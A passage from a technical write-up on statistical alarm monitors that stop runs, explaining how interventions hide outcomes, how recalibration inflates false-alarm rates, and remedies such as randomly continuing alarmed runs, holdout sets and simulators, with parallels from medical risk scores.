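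A monitor that retrained itself from scratch whenever a statistical test detected a change was worse at ranking failures than the unchanged monitor in all six sets of simulated tasks. In one set, the test typically detected the change 17 runs after it happened.

### Outcomes that interventions hide

In all these tests, runs continued after an alarm, so the researchers always learned the outcome. In practice, when an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether it would have failed, and this distorts the records. In the first section's example, 20 of 1,000 runs would fail, and the monitor stops 67 runs, including 18 of those 20. The other 933 runs include only two failures, so the failure rate appears to be 0.2% instead of 2%.

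Recalibrating on completed runs makes the monitor increasingly sensitive. Every successful run that finishes has a score below the current threshold. If the operator sets a new threshold that 5% of these runs exceed, the true false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, because the runs above the old threshold are still false alarms. After five recalibrations it is about 26%, although the records show 5% every time. The moving threshold has the same problem. It rises only after a false alarm, and if every alarm stops the run, the records never contain one. The threshold then falls by 0.005 after every success, or by half the scale after 100 successes.

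If the operator counts stopped runs as failures, the monitor's predictions will look correct whether or not those runs would have failed. If the operator instead repairs the runs and counts them as ordinary successes, the data will understate the risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows this second error in medical risk scores. A high score leads doctors to treat a patient, the treatment works, and a new model trained on the results gives similar patients a low score. If doctors respond strongly to the scores, successive models can alternate between high and low predictions for the same kind of patient.

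The most direct remedy is to let a random share of alarmed runs continue. If one in five continues, each of these runs counts five times in the records, for itself and the four that stopped. On average, this recovers the true totals of 18 correct and 49 false alarms. The estimate is rough because only about ten false alarms would be observed, which gives the estimated total of 49 a standard error of 14.

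Continuing after one alarm in five also raises the expected cost per 1,000 runs from 347 to 478, using the first section's costs. The increase depends heavily on which alarms the operator ignores. At a failure probability of 3%, just above the threshold of 2.5%, continuing costs only 0.2 more than stopping. At 40%, it costs 15 more. An operator can therefore continue after many low-risk alarms and stop after every high-risk one. This gives the most information near the threshold, where a small error in the estimate changes the decision, but it leaves the outcomes of high-risk alarms unknown, and no weighting of the observed outcomes can recover them.

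Jadhav and colleagues tested a milder form of the problem by withholding the outcomes of about half of the alarmed runs from the last layer. The layer's ranking of failures barely changed, and doubling the weight of the remaining alarmed runs didn't help. However, the threshold still used every outcome, so the test doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate would have stayed under control.

Weighting works best when software randomly chooses which runs continue, because the operator then knows the exact probability that each run continued. When people decide, the operator has to estimate that probability. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that such estimates are unreliable because doctors' trust in a risk score changes over time. They show that an operator can sometimes skip the weights and use only untreated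 cases, comparing predicted with observed risk separately at each level of predicted risk. This is valid if the decision to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if any remaining difference between treated and untreated cases stays constant over time. If a monitor stops every run above a threshold, the operator can use this method to check the estimates below the threshold but has no data above it.

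Medical researchers have also proposed a holdout set, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the risk score. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue that this can be more ethical than the alternatives, because it limits to one group the harm that inaccurate scores would otherwise do to everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm with a well-chosen holdout set grows no faster than N^(2/3) for N patients. If the population were a thousand times larger, the total harm would be at most about a hundred times greater, compared with a thousand times greater if doctors kept using an outdated score. A monitor that intervenes in a run only after raising an alarm doesn't need a full holdout set, because the outcomes of runs without an alarm are already observed. Randomising whether to intervene in the alarmed runs gives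 the same information.

Neither approach is acceptable when ignoring a single alarm could kill someone. In such cases a simulator can supply the missing outcomes, as in the robot-arm study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who restarted runs from saved moments. They first checked that a restored run repeated the original exactly when no noise was added. That check shows that the simulator gives repeatable results, but after a change in the real world, the operator also has to show that it reproduces the new conditions, which takes new observations of the real system.
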